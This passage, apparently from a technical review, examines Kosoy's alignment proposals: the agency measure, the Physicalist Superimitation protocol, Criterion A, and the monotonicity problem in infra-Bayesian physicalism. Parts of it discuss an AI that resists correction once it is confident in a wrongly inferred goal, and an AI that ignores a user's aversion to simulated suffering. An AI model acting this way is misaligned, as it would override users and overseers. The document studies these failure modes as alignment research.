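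Chess shows why this happens. The rules fit in a short program, and so does a perfect player that searches every possible continuation, although no computer could finish the search. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the program, so by that measure playing perfect chess is hardly more complicated than describing what it means to win. A grandmaster's knowledge is useful because it replaces most of the search, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the computation this saves.

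Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it was why she expected this version of ADAM to be only a toy model. She had already sketched a different measure of complexity, a weighted sum of a program's length, its memory use and the logarithm of its running time. It counts both the computation that prepares a policy, which is comparable to training, and the computation that carries it out. Because of the logarithm, a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing down n bits. Playing perfect chess then has high complexity, while checking whether someone has won still has low complexity.

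The difference between checking and achieving a goal seems to be a much better basis for recognising human agency than program length alone. But a realistic version would need a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world, is rich enough to describe the real one, and still allows efficient planning. Finding such a prior is an open problem in Kosoy's agenda.

In the toy version, a finite-state machine with n internal states takes on the order of n log n bits to describe, so its agency score cannot be much higher than that. In a related exchange, a commenter argued for a lower limit, because a short program could match any machine up to a given size by trying them all and imitating the best one. Kosoy answered that the program could not tell which machine was best, because their expected utilities depend on the Solomonoff prior. It could approximate the answer using some digits of Chaitin's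 constant, the probability that a random program halts, but those digits would make the program longer. High scores for computable policies therefore seem to depend on information that no short program can produce, however long it runs, and this information has little to do with what distinguishes a person from a rock.

### Whether a policy has only one goal

An AI can detect agents with only a score, but to serve the user it also needs the utility function that produced the score. Kosoy simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent's prior is known. The candidates are then the utility functions with the highest or nearly highest scores. She expects the answer to become more definite as agency increases, but she doesn't expect a stable answer for everything, since a rock, for example, has no canonical utility function.

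Her uniqueness conjecture concerns the extreme case of infinite agency. She conjectures that if a policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, with the same prior, then U₁ and U₂ are locally equivalent. This means that around every possible infinite history there is a set of similar histories on which U₁ = aU₂ + b, for some positive number a and some number b. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which policy is best, so no method could remove that ambiguity. Under the conjecture, a and b can differ from one part of the space of histories to another, because rewards can change slightly a limited number of times without affecting the best policy.

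Kosoy later marked the conjecture as false as stated, though other versions might be true. She considered four possible repairs:

- Let the utility depend only on observations and not on actions.
- Restrict the conjecture to a special class of reward functions that she calls instrumental.
- Compare the utility functions only on histories that can occur under the policy.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after histories it would never produce.

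She worried that comparing only possible histories would be too weak for an AI meant to improve on its user's behaviour. It was also unclear how to extend the requirement of optimality after impossible histories to agents with finite agency, the only kind that exists.

A commenter then found a counterexample to the version with utilities that depend only on observations. An agent has two actions and can see two observations, o₁ and o₂. Let k be the number of times it sees o₁ before it first sees o₂. The utility functions are

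$$U_1=1-2^{-k},\qquad U_2=1-3^{-k}$$

and both equal 1 if the agent never sees o₂. Each prefers a larger k, and under reasonable assumptions about the prior, always taking the first action is optimal for both. But they are not locally equivalent, because near the history in which o₁ repeats forever no single choice of a and b works for every k.

The two functions treat risk differently. If the choice is between a guaranteed k of 1 and a coin toss that gives either k = 0 or an endless run of o₁, both options are worth 1/2 under U₁, but under U₂ the guaranteed result is worth 2/3 and the coin toss 1/2. If an agent's best policy is always to take the first action, its behavior doesn't show which function it has.

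This would be harmless if the AI and its user faced the same choices. But a more capable AI will have options that its user never had, including gambles like the one above, so ambiguity that never affected the user's choices could affect the AI's. Kosoy has emphasised that the aim is behaviour that serves the user's unknown utility function, which does not always require identifying that function. She had earlier conjectured that for a sufficiently intelligent policy, a plan that is optimal for one candidate utility function would be almost optimal for any other, but she thought her formal statement of this was also false.

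### Whether humans have utility functions

Everything so far assumes that a person pursues some utility function, at least approximately. Many people object that humans are too irrational or incoherent for this. Kosoy replies that people correct many of their irrational choices once they learn of them. She also argues, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that alignment is inherently a normative problem. Calling an AI "safe" or "good", or asking which design to choose, makes sense only if people have reasonably well-defined values and can choose according to them.

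She compares this to talking about the sun's centre of mass. It is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun, and their positions are fuzzy according to quantum theory, but astronomers can still use the concept. Human values could be similarly imprecise and still definite enough for an AI to serve.

This is a good reply to someone who wants aligned AI but denies that people have values at all. It does not show that those values take the form of a single utility function. Kosoy's argument for that rests mainly on the success of theories that use expected utility, such as game theory and control theory. She regards theorems that derive expected utility from a few axioms of rational choice as further evidence, but not proof. She thinks a useful objection would have to offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility cannot solve.

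A more specific difficulty is that people's mistakes follow patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An agency measure based on how well people pursue a goal could count a regular bias as a goal. In the example with 20 choices, suppose a 3-bit rule predicts the agent's two mistakes. A utility function that includes the rule takes 11 bits and makes all 20 choices correct. It scores 9, against 4.3 for the original goal, so the measure would treat the mistakes as something the agent wanted.

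Kosoy's claim that people correct their irrational choices suggests a way to distinguish mistakes from preferences. A policy covers every possible history, including those in which someone explains a bias to the person. If the person then stops making the mistake, a utility function that rewards it fits those histories poorly. How well this works depends on how consistently people respond to explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss research by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Other studies found that the order of questions can change what people say about their values. A person's reaction to one explanation may therefore not be enough to determine which of their choices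 were mistakes.

Kosoy attributes much human irrationality to limited computing power and information. Other researchers have tried to develop this idea by treating biases as the best use of a limited mind. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might explain many biases in theory, but consider it extremely difficult to do in practice. They also point out that the approach they have in mind wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A version of ADAM that penalised computation might avoid that assumption by inferring the goal and the computational limits together, but it would have to distinguish the two from the same behaviour.

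People might also consist of several agents with different goals, or have preferences that change over time. Someone may plan to save money next year but prefer to spend it when the time comes. Kosoy accepts that the framework may need an extension for such cases, but she thinks the parts of a person, or the same person at different times, might cooperate so closely that they act as one agent. She studies the simplest model first and abandons it only if it proves inadequate. If the parts do not cooperate, a measure that returns a single utility function could describe a compromise that none of them would endorse.

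## Physicalist Superimitation, 2023: the assembled protocol set against robust delegation

Physicalist Superimitation (PSI) combines the agent detector, the test for the user and the inference of the user's utility function into a single rule for choosing a policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out this rule in a few lines of ordinary language. Kosoy calls it an informal model and plans to develop it into a rigorous toy model and later a more realistic one. In later LessWrong posts, up to June 2025, Kosoy announced several papers on learning theory but no fuller specification of PSI.

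### The steps of the protocol

For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI does the following:

1. It finds all the agents that exist under the hypothesis.
2. It picks out the user, the agent in a tight causal loop with the AI from the start.
3. If there is no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis.
4. Otherwise, it infers the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest prior expected utility. Under each hypothesis, the utility that counts is that of the user found there. With ordinary probabilities, the rule is

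$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{h\in S}w_h\,E_h^{\pi}[U_h]$$

where S is the set of hypotheses with exactly one user, w_h is the prior weight of hypothesis h, and E_h^π[U_h] is the utility that the user in h can expect if the AI follows the policy π. The AI chooses π before it observes anything, but a policy covers every possible history, so the AI can still respond to evidence.

The rule defines what the AI should maximise but not how to compute it. No real machine could examine every hypothesis in a rich prior. Kosoy hopes that a practical algorithm could approximate the result, just as some learning algorithms come close to the best policy for a small Markov decision process without tracking every hypothesis.

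When the AI adds up the utilities of different users, its choice depends on how each utility function is scaled. Suppose hypothesis h₁ has weight 0.7, h₂ has weight 0.2, and the AI has discarded the remaining 0.1. Policy A is worth 1 to the user in h₁ and 0 to the user in h₂, and policy B is worth 0 to the first user and 1 to the second. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.2, so the AI chooses A. Multiplying the utility function in h₂ by 10 leaves that user's preferences unchanged, but B now scores 2 and the AI chooses B. A user's behaviour does not determine the scale of their utility function, so the protocol needs a rule for setting it, and the 2023 specification does not include one.

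To fix the way the simple version combines preferences, Kosoy proposes Nash bargaining, which would maximise the product of the possible users' gains over a fallback policy. Rescaling one user's utility does not change which policy has the largest product, but she takes the fallback from the simple version, where scale still matters. In the example, neither policy improves on the other for both users, so bargaining would keep whichever one the scaling had selected. In 2022 she also considered letting each hypothesis vote on the policy in proportion to its weight. Voting avoids the problem of scale, but here h₁ would always outvote h₂, however much was at stake for the user in h₂.

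### Doing better than the user

Superimitation means taking another agent's policy as input and pursuing the same goals significantly better than that agent does. Kosoy calls the first agent the "original" and the agent that improves on it the "imitator". Research on inverse reinforcement learning usually aims for behaviour as good as the original's, or better only because it is less noisy. That would be of little use here, since people want an AI to help with things they cannot do themselves.

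The agency measure alone cannot produce this improvement. An AI can presumably infer a utility function exactly only from an ideal agent, which would already pursue it as well as possible. An AI could pursue a real person's utility function more effectively than the person does, but it would infer that function somewhat inaccurately, and Kosoy acknowledges that the error might cancel the benefit.

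The imitator can be guaranteed to beat the user if it infers the user's utility function accurately enough. Suppose the best policy is worth 1 by the user's real utility function, the user's own policy is worth 1 − d, and the inferred function misjudges the value of every policy by at most e. The inferred function then gives the best policy a value of at least 1 − e. The policy the imitator prefers must score at least as high, so its real value is at least 1 − 2e. The imitator is therefore certain to beat the user if 2e is less than d. For a user who achieves 0.8, the error has to stay below 0.1. As the user gets closer to ideal, e should shrink, but so does d, and the guarantee holds only if e shrinks fast enough to stay below d/2. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains no bound of this kind.

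Kosoy proposes to solve this by giving the imitator capabilities that the user lacks. A user might act almost optimally given a human's senses, hands and brain, and so reveal a fairly definite utility function. An AI with greater capabilities could still satisfy that function much better than the user does.

#### More inputs and outputs

In the simplest arrangement, the imitator has more possible actions and observations than the original, and each corresponds to one of the original's. For example, the original might see only "dark" or "light", while the imitator's camera distinguishes 256 shades. The 128 darkest shades translate to "dark" and the rest to "light". The imitator evaluates one of its own histories by translating it into the original's terms and applying the original's utility function.

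The flaw is that the imitator then pursues the user's experiences for itself. If the user enjoys music, the AI gets a high score by receiving signals that translate into the experience of enjoying music. Kosoy objects that this is very different from the user having the experience.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes superimitation in similar terms, with one function that maps the original's actions to the imitator's and another that does the same for observations. The imitation succeeds if the imitator satisfies the preferences that it infers through these functions. But because the functions map from the original to the imitator, they may not cover actions that only the imitator can take, which are the ones for which the AI most needs guidance. The definition also doesn't specify how to infer the preferences,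 so it is more a notation for the task than a solution.

In another arrangement, the original and the imitator act side by side, as in the value-learning game with the toddler. Unlike the helper in that game, the imitator knows the original's complete policy in advance. It sees everything the original sees and does, and maximises the original's utility function. Kosoy calls this an experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. If utility depends on what the original observes, the imitator can raise it by controlling those observations. It is also unclear how a machine could watch a person so completely.

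Solving the value ontology problem might fix both arrangements, because utility could then depend on facts beyond anyone's observations. Kosoy would still find them disappointing, because an AI whose only advantage was better sensors and more limbs would lack what she calls "cognitive power" and might not be able to compete with other AI systems.

#### More computing power

Her preferred source of advantage comes from metacognitive agents, which act on the world and also have an internal interface for running programs and observing their outputs. Such an agent forms beliefs about computations the same way it does about the world. An imitator with better hardware could run programs faster than the original, or run programs that the original could never run.

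Suppose the combination of a safe is the larger of the two prime factors of a long number printed on its door. A person who wants the contents knows this rule but cannot factor the number. An AI with the same view of the door and the same access to the dial can open the safe if it has enough computing power, so its advantage comes entirely from thinking.

The idea also broadens what counts as a person's policy. Kosoy suspects that a metacognitive version of her agency measure would treat part of a person's inner mental life as input and output through the internal interface. The AI would then infer the user's values from how they reason as well as from what they visibly do. For example, a user who spends an hour trying to factor the number and gives up without turning the dial has still shown that they want the safe open.

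The AI also cannot assume that running more computation is harmless, because a program might exploit a hardware fault. Kosoy thinks it reasonable to assume that most programs have no irreversible side effects, and suggests slightly randomising the code the AI runs as one possible protection against those that do.

### Criterion A

Kosoy's formal target is a condition she calls Criterion A. An AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the expectation of the user's utility function by the user's own beliefs. In symbols, its policy π should satisfy

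$$E_{\zeta_H}^{\pi}[U_H]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}E_{\zeta_H}^{\pi'}[U_H]-\delta$$

where U_H is the user's utility function, ζ_H is the user's beliefs and δ is a small number. Kosoy argues that a user choosing which AI to run would be rational to choose one that meets this condition, since users can judge the options only by their own beliefs and values.

A more capable AI that is held to a person's beliefs can start from those beliefs and gather more evidence. Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, and the user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is X and a 40 per cent chance that it is Y. Each illness has a treatment that cures it and does nothing for the other. Without further information, the user would treat X and expect a 60 per cent chance of a cure. An AI with the same starting beliefs runs a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever illness the patient has, and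 treats the illness the test finds. By the user's own beliefs, this policy has a 90 per cent chance of curing the patient.

If the AI instead starts out believing that X is 99 per cent likely, it still considers X about 92 per cent likely after a test that points to Y, so it always treats X. The user expects this policy to succeed with probability 0.6, even though the AI wants the same cure and has the same test. Sharing the user's goals is therefore not enough for Criterion A. PSI calculates expected utility with the AI's prior, so it meets the criterion only if that prior leads to beliefs close enough to the user's, a condition Kosoy calls epistemic alignment.

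#### Why not corrigibility?

Many researchers would prefer a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, because its designers might have made a mistake. Kosoy considers corrigibility a rather unnatural concept and therefore especially hard to formalise and build. She thinks some weak versions might be feasible, such as the Hippocratic principle, which is meant to stop an AI from causing catastrophes through ignorance.

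An AI that follows PSI might still consult its user while it is unsure what the user wants, because the user's answers are evidence about which program the user is. This reason to listen disappears as the AI becomes more confident. If it had confidently inferred the wrong utility function, the user's protests would give it no reason to stop. In 2022 Kosoy listed "inherent incorrigibility" among the weaknesses of PreDCA, because an AI that was sure it had identified the right people would defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions required. She hoped that tools for reading the AI's internal workings would reduce the danger.

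### Pointers, proxies and trust

In PSI, agent detection and user identification take the place of Demski and Garrabrant's stable pointer to value. This is the part of robust delegation that PSI restates most completely. The AI has no reward signal to seize, and it gains nothing by drugging the user because it infers the user's values only from the user's past.

Two of the partial solutions known in 2018 reappear in a stronger form. Dewey's observation-utility maximisers need a human to supply a prior over utility functions and some means of recognising humans, whereas PSI would derive both from general definitions of agency and causality. Everitt and colleagues protected feedback about one state by taking it from another, while PSI takes the definition of value entirely from the time before the AI began to influence the user. MIRI described the challenge as putting the original, less capable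 agent into the feedback loop in the right way. Kosoy's answer is to let the AI learn from the user's later reactions without letting them redefine its goal.

This pointer could fail for a user like the toddler, who may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything. If a user's agency score fell below the threshold, the AI would find no user under the true hypothesis and discard that hypothesis. The protocol therefore works only for people who are coherent enough, which Demski and Garrabrant's confused principal may not be.

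#### Error in the inferred utility

Goodhart's law still applies under PSI, because an inferred utility function is still a proxy for the real one. PSI should avoid the causal form fairly well, since the AI maximises a function of what happens in the universe, not an instrument reading. It would act on something merely correlated with its goal, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain, only if it misunderstood the causes involved. Adversaries can enter through the AI's prior, which may include hypotheses that they are simulating its world.

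Noise in the inference is harder to dismiss. In 2022 Kosoy expected the utility function of a less than ideal agent to be somewhat ambiguous, and thought one could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or with a risk-averse method. Suppose two candidate functions fit the user equally well. The first assigns 1 to policy A and 0.7 to policy B, and the second assigns them 0.1 and 0.6. An arbitrary choice may select the first function and therefore policy A, which is nearly worthless if the second function is correct. A risk-averse AI would judge each policy by its lower value and choose B. This comparison also requires a common scale for the two functions, so the scaling problem arises even within a single hypothesis.

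The extremal form is the most serious for PSI, which allows unlimited optimisation. Kosoy sees an advantage in letting the AI pursue goals directly, with no limits on its knowledge, methods or impact, and no requirement that humans understand its plans. Unlike a quantiliser, the AI does not stay near familiar actions, so its safety depends on the inferred function being accurate even for policies unlike anything the user has tried. The error e in the earlier calculation must therefore stay small for every policy the AI might choose.

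Exact inference would not fully remove the danger. MIRI asked whether a prior can be relied on to reveal the faults in plans that an optimiser selected because they scored well under that prior. Human judgement probably can't be relied on in this way, so an AI that judges values exactly as a human does may still have the problem. Criterion A is vulnerable to it because it measures success by the user's beliefs. If the user wrongly believes a reckless plan is safe, an AI that meets the criterion may carry it out. Evidence would usually correct the mistake, but it would come too late if the plan led into a trap.

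#### Trust without prediction

Criterion A is PSI's counterpart to Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. In the medical example, the user doesn't know which treatment the AI will choose, but expects the choice to be right 90 per cent of the time. A proof that an AI meets Criterion A would give the user this kind of trust in every decision the AI makes. It would also avoid the Löbian obstacle in its original form, because the user would need to believe only one theorem about one design rather than everything the AI could ever prove.

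The 2019 delegation theorem guaranteed low regret in each of N possible worlds, whereas Criterion A averages over worlds, weighted by the user's beliefs. An AI could therefore satisfy the criterion and still do badly in a world that the user thought very unlikely. But the 2019 theorem assumed that the AI's reward measured what the user valued, while Criterion A includes the user's utility function in the guarantee.

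In the safe example, a logically omniscient agent already knows the factors of the number on the door, so it gains nothing from extra computing power. A real user is unsure of the factors and would value an AI that could find them. Criterion A can express this only if ζ_H treats the outputs of programs as uncertain, as metacognitive agents and physicalist hypotheses do. Kosoy's framework therefore avoids assuming logical omniscience in principle, but no theorem yet shows that a user with realistic uncertainty should trust an AI built according to PSI.

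### An AI's trust in its own successors

PSI is designed for the case in which a human builds an AI. It does not directly address the other cases of robust delegation, in which an agent relies on its future self or an AI builds a more intelligent AI.

In the formal specification, robust delegation is not a problem, because the AI's chosen policy is already the best one and no successor could improve on it. A real AI could only approximate that policy, and might do better by building a more capable machine. It would have a reason to pass on its goal, because a successor with the same utility function would usually serve that function best. But the AI might not be able to recognise a faithful successor, and the specification has no step for judging a program too capable for the AI to predict.

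The AI could not safely solve this by building its successor to follow PSI from the beginning. If the successor starts up in contact only with the first AI, the causal-loop test identifies the first AI as the user, so the successor infers the first AI's utility function instead of the human's. This inference may be quite accurate if the first AI is close to ideal, but the successor inherits any mistake the first AI made about the human and may add its own. If the human is in an equally tight loop, the successor finds two users under the true hypothesis and discards that hypothesis. The first AI might do better to copy its utility function into the successor, but it would still have to verify that the successor pursued that function.

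Kosoy's work on metacognitive agents comes closest to filling this gap. Such an agent might hypothesize that a certain program generates the external world. It may be unable to compute that program's consequences at first, but it can learn about them by running other programs. Some of its hypotheses describe priors over worlds in this way, so learning about computation can arguably improve how it learns about everything else. Kosoy contrasts this with logical induction, Garrabrant's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs only in the long run, does not address how well an agent achieves its goals, and does not use its knowledge to improve its own learning.

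In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group CORAL, Kosoy writes that the theory of metacognitive agents would lead to a formalisation of recursive self-improvement. She lists these agents among the group's main areas of work and describes PSI as one candidate for an alignment protocol.

If this research succeeds, it would cover an agent that improves by learning, a problem Garrabrant considered the same as building a successor. It might not cover an agent that rewrites itself. Infra-Bayesian physicalism identifies an agent by its source code, so new code that behaves differently is a different program. Trusting that program would require a result about other agents, not just a guarantee about the original agent's own learning.

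### Locking in one reading of values

Robust delegation, if it works, makes a successor keep the goals it received. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, expected PreDCA to leave "an indelible fingerprint on the future". He contrasted preserving a small set of well-understood values that would keep humanity alive with preserving everything that a person's behaviour implies, which he described as extremely messy and full of unexamined assumptions. PreDCA would do the second, and PSI inherits this feature. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, including those the user has never thought about, so the inferred function leaves no questions for later generations to settle unless the user's values favour leaving them open.

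The hope behind the protocol is that a correct theory of preferences would remove the unwanted details. Soto doubted that even a very capable framework could separate nearly universal values from a civilisation's quirks, because the biases are so many and so systematic. The agency measure partly supports his doubt, because a regular bias can count as a goal under it. If a whole society shares the bias, comparing the user with their neighbours would not reveal it.

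As Soto understood Kosoy, she believes that some lock-in is inevitable and wants to find the best kind by understanding agency and preferences. In his reading, she is pessimistic about proposals that leave these decisions to future humanity, and thinks alignment requires a watertight theory of agents. He considered her protocol probably the most serious attempt to make something like coherent extrapolated volition workable. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

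Kosoy's position is reasonable if the alternative is an AI with no definite goal that anyone can check. It is less persuasive if the alternative is an AI that has a narrower task and that people can still correct, which is the option she considers hardest to formalise. MIRI listed an agent's possibly incomplete understanding of its own goals as one source of difficulty. PSI partly allows for this, because the user's program determines how they would respond to arguments and experiences they have not yet had. But the AI decides how much weight to give those responses when it infers the utility function. If a person would change their mind after ten years of reflection, their program determines both their current opinions and their later ones, and the 2023 specification has no rule for which the AI should serve.

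## The monotonicity problem and attempts to repair it, 2021–2026

The 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism cannot represent a user's preference that some computation not run. Its monotonicity principle requires that running more computations never lowers an outcome's value, so an AI built on the framework could not regard a simulation of someone in agony as worse than no simulation. Such an AI might identify its user perfectly and still fail to acquire the user's goals. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue with the framework", and therefore with PSI.

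### Where the principle comes from

The monotonicity principle follows because the bridge transform cannot establish that a program is not running. In the triples (y, α, x) to which the transform assigns weight, a smaller α means that the physical facts determine more outputs, so more programs are running.

Kosoy and Appel proved that if the transform accepts a triple, it also accepts the same triple with any smaller α that still contains y. When the transform varies the outputs, a smaller α only makes it delete more weight, and a hypothesis that allows some distribution of weight also allows any lighter one. The 2021 transform therefore never rules out the extreme case in which α contains only y, meaning the universe runs every program.

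An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its worst case. If its loss is higher when a program runs, the worst case is always that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel showed that any loss function L therefore gives the same expected losses as

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\beta\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\beta}L(y,\beta)$$

L^max is the highest loss possible if the universe runs at least the programs that α implies. It never falls when fewer programs run, so every agent in the framework behaves as if it obeyed the monotonicity principle, whatever loss function its designers give it.

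Kosoy's simplest example is a selfish agent with two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent can prefer either colour, but it must rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both, in separate runs of its program, as the best. On a larger scale, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding another world with no causal connection to this one can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which Kosoy and Appel saw as an obstacle to getting such an agent to shut down.

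### A preference that breaks it

Suppose program S simulates a person in agony. The user assigns a loss of 1 if the universe runs S and 0 if it does not. L^max is 1 in both cases, so the AI has no reason to prevent the simulation. If the user has the opposite preference, with a loss of 0 if S runs and 1 if it does not, L^max equals L and the problem does not arise.

A second program can turn this indifference into a preference opposite to the user's. Suppose this program, V, simulates a person enjoying an afternoon, and the user assigns an extra loss of 0.1 if V does not run. Both programs run on one computer, which the AI can leave on or switch off.

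| Programs running | User's loss | Loss the AI acts on |
|---|---:|---:|
| S and V | 1 | 1 |
| V only | 0 | 1 |
| S only | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The user would switch the computer off, which cuts the loss from 1 to 0.1. The AI leaves it on because, under L^max, switching it off raises the loss from 1 to 1.1.

A reader of the 2021 article asked how the framework could model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the end of the universe. Kosoy said she didn't know, but one possibility she listed was that an agent can never be certain what follows its death, because it has never died. If it gives some weight to an afterlife, death no longer ranks as the worst outcome, and a person who prefers death to agony could be described as having a prior that leans against believing in death. This description can reproduce the person's choices, but only by attributing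 to them a belief that many such people would deny. An AI that inferred the belief along with the values might act on it.

### Three models of the user

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three ways to deal with the problem in PSI. They depend on whether the user is a physicalist agent, and on whether the AI is one too.

#### A physicalist user

In the first option, both humans and the AI are physicalist agents. PSI would infer the user's values with a physicalist version of ADAM, and the AI could adopt them without translation. One apparent obstacle is that a physicalist agent locates itself by its source code, and people do not know their own. Kosoy replies that only the procedure measuring a person's agency needs the code.

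The drawback is that the monotonicity principle then applies to people, so one has to explain why humans would accept it after full reflection. Kosoy wrote that every explanation she could imagine required "biting bullets". For example, a person who had thought carefully and still preferred an empty universe to one containing only torture would have to be mistaken. Her alternative was to extend or overhaul the framework to remove the principle.

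She also doubted this option for a more general reason. People took many centuries to accept that they have no special place in the universe, and they are still confused about free will and quantum physics. She expects physicalist agents would not have these difficulties.

#### A Cartesian user and a transcartesian AI

In the second option, the user is a Cartesian agent, and the AI gives the user's viewpoint the privileged place that a Cartesian agent would give its own. Kosoy calls such an AI transcartesian. In her sketch, each hypothesis includes an extra map τ, which takes a physical state x to the history of the user's actions and observations in that state. The hypothesis may give weight only to pairs (y, x) that satisfy

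$$ha\sqsubseteq\tau(x)\;\Rightarrow\;a=G_0^{\,y}(h)$$

G₀ is the user's program. The condition requires that if the user's history begins with h followed by the action a, then G₀ returns a for h in the computational universe y. The loss function can now depend directly on the user's history, with no monotonicity constraint, so it can assign a higher loss to a long life of agony than to a short life.

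However, τ is a bridge rule, which the physicalist framework was supposed to make unnecessary. Its length counts against the true hypothesis, so a transcartesian AI may believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist AI would reject. Kosoy argues that this is not an alignment problem, because the user would find the same hypothesis just as compelling. That is true under Criterion A, which judges the AI by the user's beliefs. But a capable AI might draw conclusions from the user's prior that the user has never drawn, and act on them.

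The monotonicity constraint also returns when the user never observes the suffering. A loss function that depends only on the user's history is unaffected by program S running on a distant computer. Kosoy allows hybrid loss functions that also depend on which computations the universe runs, but they must be monotonic in that part. She mentions a possible extension to users who care about hidden facts, which an AI would need in order to share an aversion to distant suffering.

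#### A Cartesian user and a physicalist AI

The third option keeps the physicalist AI and translates the user's Cartesian loss function into a physicalist one. For an agent that cares only about its own history, the 2021 translation is

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X_{y\alpha}}\;\max_{d\,\sqsupseteq\, h}L(d)$$

X_{yα} is the set of histories that the agent's program actually goes through, and d ranges over the complete lives that could continue the history h. If a history stops early, the formula uses the worst continuation. If there are several histories, it uses only the best one.

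Suppose the universe runs two copies of a person, who live full lives with losses of 0.2 and 0.9. The translated loss is 0.2, so the second copy's misery makes no difference. Now suppose there is only one copy, and the worst life it could have lived has a loss of 1. Dying early then counts as a loss of 1, so a full life of misery at 0.9 ranks as better than an early death, even if the person would have chosen death.

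Kosoy acknowledges that PSI would not truly share the user's values under this option, because it would ignore any negative value the user places on running certain computations. She hesitantly suggests that the difference might not matter much, because PSI has no strong incentive to run such computations. This gives some reassurance about harm the AI might cause on purpose, but it does not help when someone else runs the computation, as in the example with the computer, or when the AI would find a detailed simulation of a suffering person useful for making predictions.

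### The conservative bridge transform

The repair Kosoy later announced resembles one she and Appel considered in 2021. They noticed that keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform, those with the largest α, would avoid monotonicity. They saw this as a poor shortcut because it would break the rule that a more informative hypothesis should only narrow the agent's uncertainty, and they expected this to harm learning. Soto also thought an ad hoc fix would be inadequate.

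Kosoy's repair begins with a new definition of a hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which Marcus Ogren published on the Alignment Forum in April 2025, calls it a computationalist hypothesis. This is an imprecise belief Θ about pairs (y, α), with no physical state, that meets two conditions:

$$\operatorname{supp}\Theta\subseteq \mathrm{el}_\Gamma$$

$$\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma}(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma})_*\Theta\subseteq\Theta\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

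The first condition requires the actual outputs y to be in α. The second requires that if several computational universes are compatible with the physical facts under Θ, Θ allows any of them to be the actual one. For example, if there are three computational universes and Θ allows universe 1 to be actual with α = {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow universes 2 and 3 to be actual with the same α. An agent therefore cannot be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe has computed it.

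In Kosoy's informal reading, the second condition means that if a program's output determines whether another program runs, the first must run too, and that if two programs are logically equivalent, either both run or neither does. The 2021 framework required more than this, and the extra requirement produced monotonicity.

To get such a hypothesis from a theory of physics, one applies the conservative bridge transform, which has three steps:

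1. Apply the 2021 bridge transform.
2. Keep only the distributions whose α cannot be made any larger, which are those that imply as little computation as possible.
3. Apply every rule s to these distributions, which restores the second condition, and then add the mixtures and lighter distributions that an imprecise belief must contain.

Kosoy describes the result as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

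In the earlier one-bit example, both transforms imply that the program runs under hypothesis A, where the record always equals its output. Under hypothesis B, where the record is always 0, the 2021 transform leaves open whether the program runs, while the conservative transform implies that it is idle. If the program is the simulation of agony, the conservative transform gives a loss of 1 under A and 0 under B, so the AI has a reason to bring about B.

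Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, and that every computationalist hypothesis can arise this way, including those under which certain programs are not running. Ogren also proves that mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses, and offers this as weak evidence that the definition is natural. These results make the repair less ad hoc than discarding the troublesome part of the old transform.

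#### What the repair costs

The new transform still has the defect that Kosoy and Appel foresaw. Ogren's counterexample has one physical state and a program with two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output or its relation to physics concludes with confidence that the two are unconnected, so the program is not running. If the agent then adopts a more informative hypothesis that fixes the output as 1, the transform implies that the program is running, so the added information has introduced a possibility that the agent had excluded.

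This could matter for an AI meant to prevent suffering. Under the 2021 transform, the agent could never rule out the worst case. Under the conservative transform, an AI with only a crude model of some machine may conclude that no one is suffering inside it, because nothing in the model implies that such a computation must run. A more detailed model might change that conclusion, but the AI would first need a reason to examine the machine more closely.

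Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still expresses something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that it is not, which limits the guarantees researchers can hope to prove. A user can now want a computation not to run, but the AI may have no reliable way to confirm that it isn't running.

Another difficulty concerns the AI's own thinking. Running a simulation so detailed that it contains a suffering mind is often called mindcrime. An AI that shared its user's aversion to mindcrime would use rough estimates instead of detailed simulations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* warns that this caution might interfere with learning, and suggests that the AI could disregard mindcrime on a single trusted computer. That exception would bring back a small part of the original problem, since the AI would again ignore some computations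 that its user wants to prevent.

#### Whether anyone has checked it

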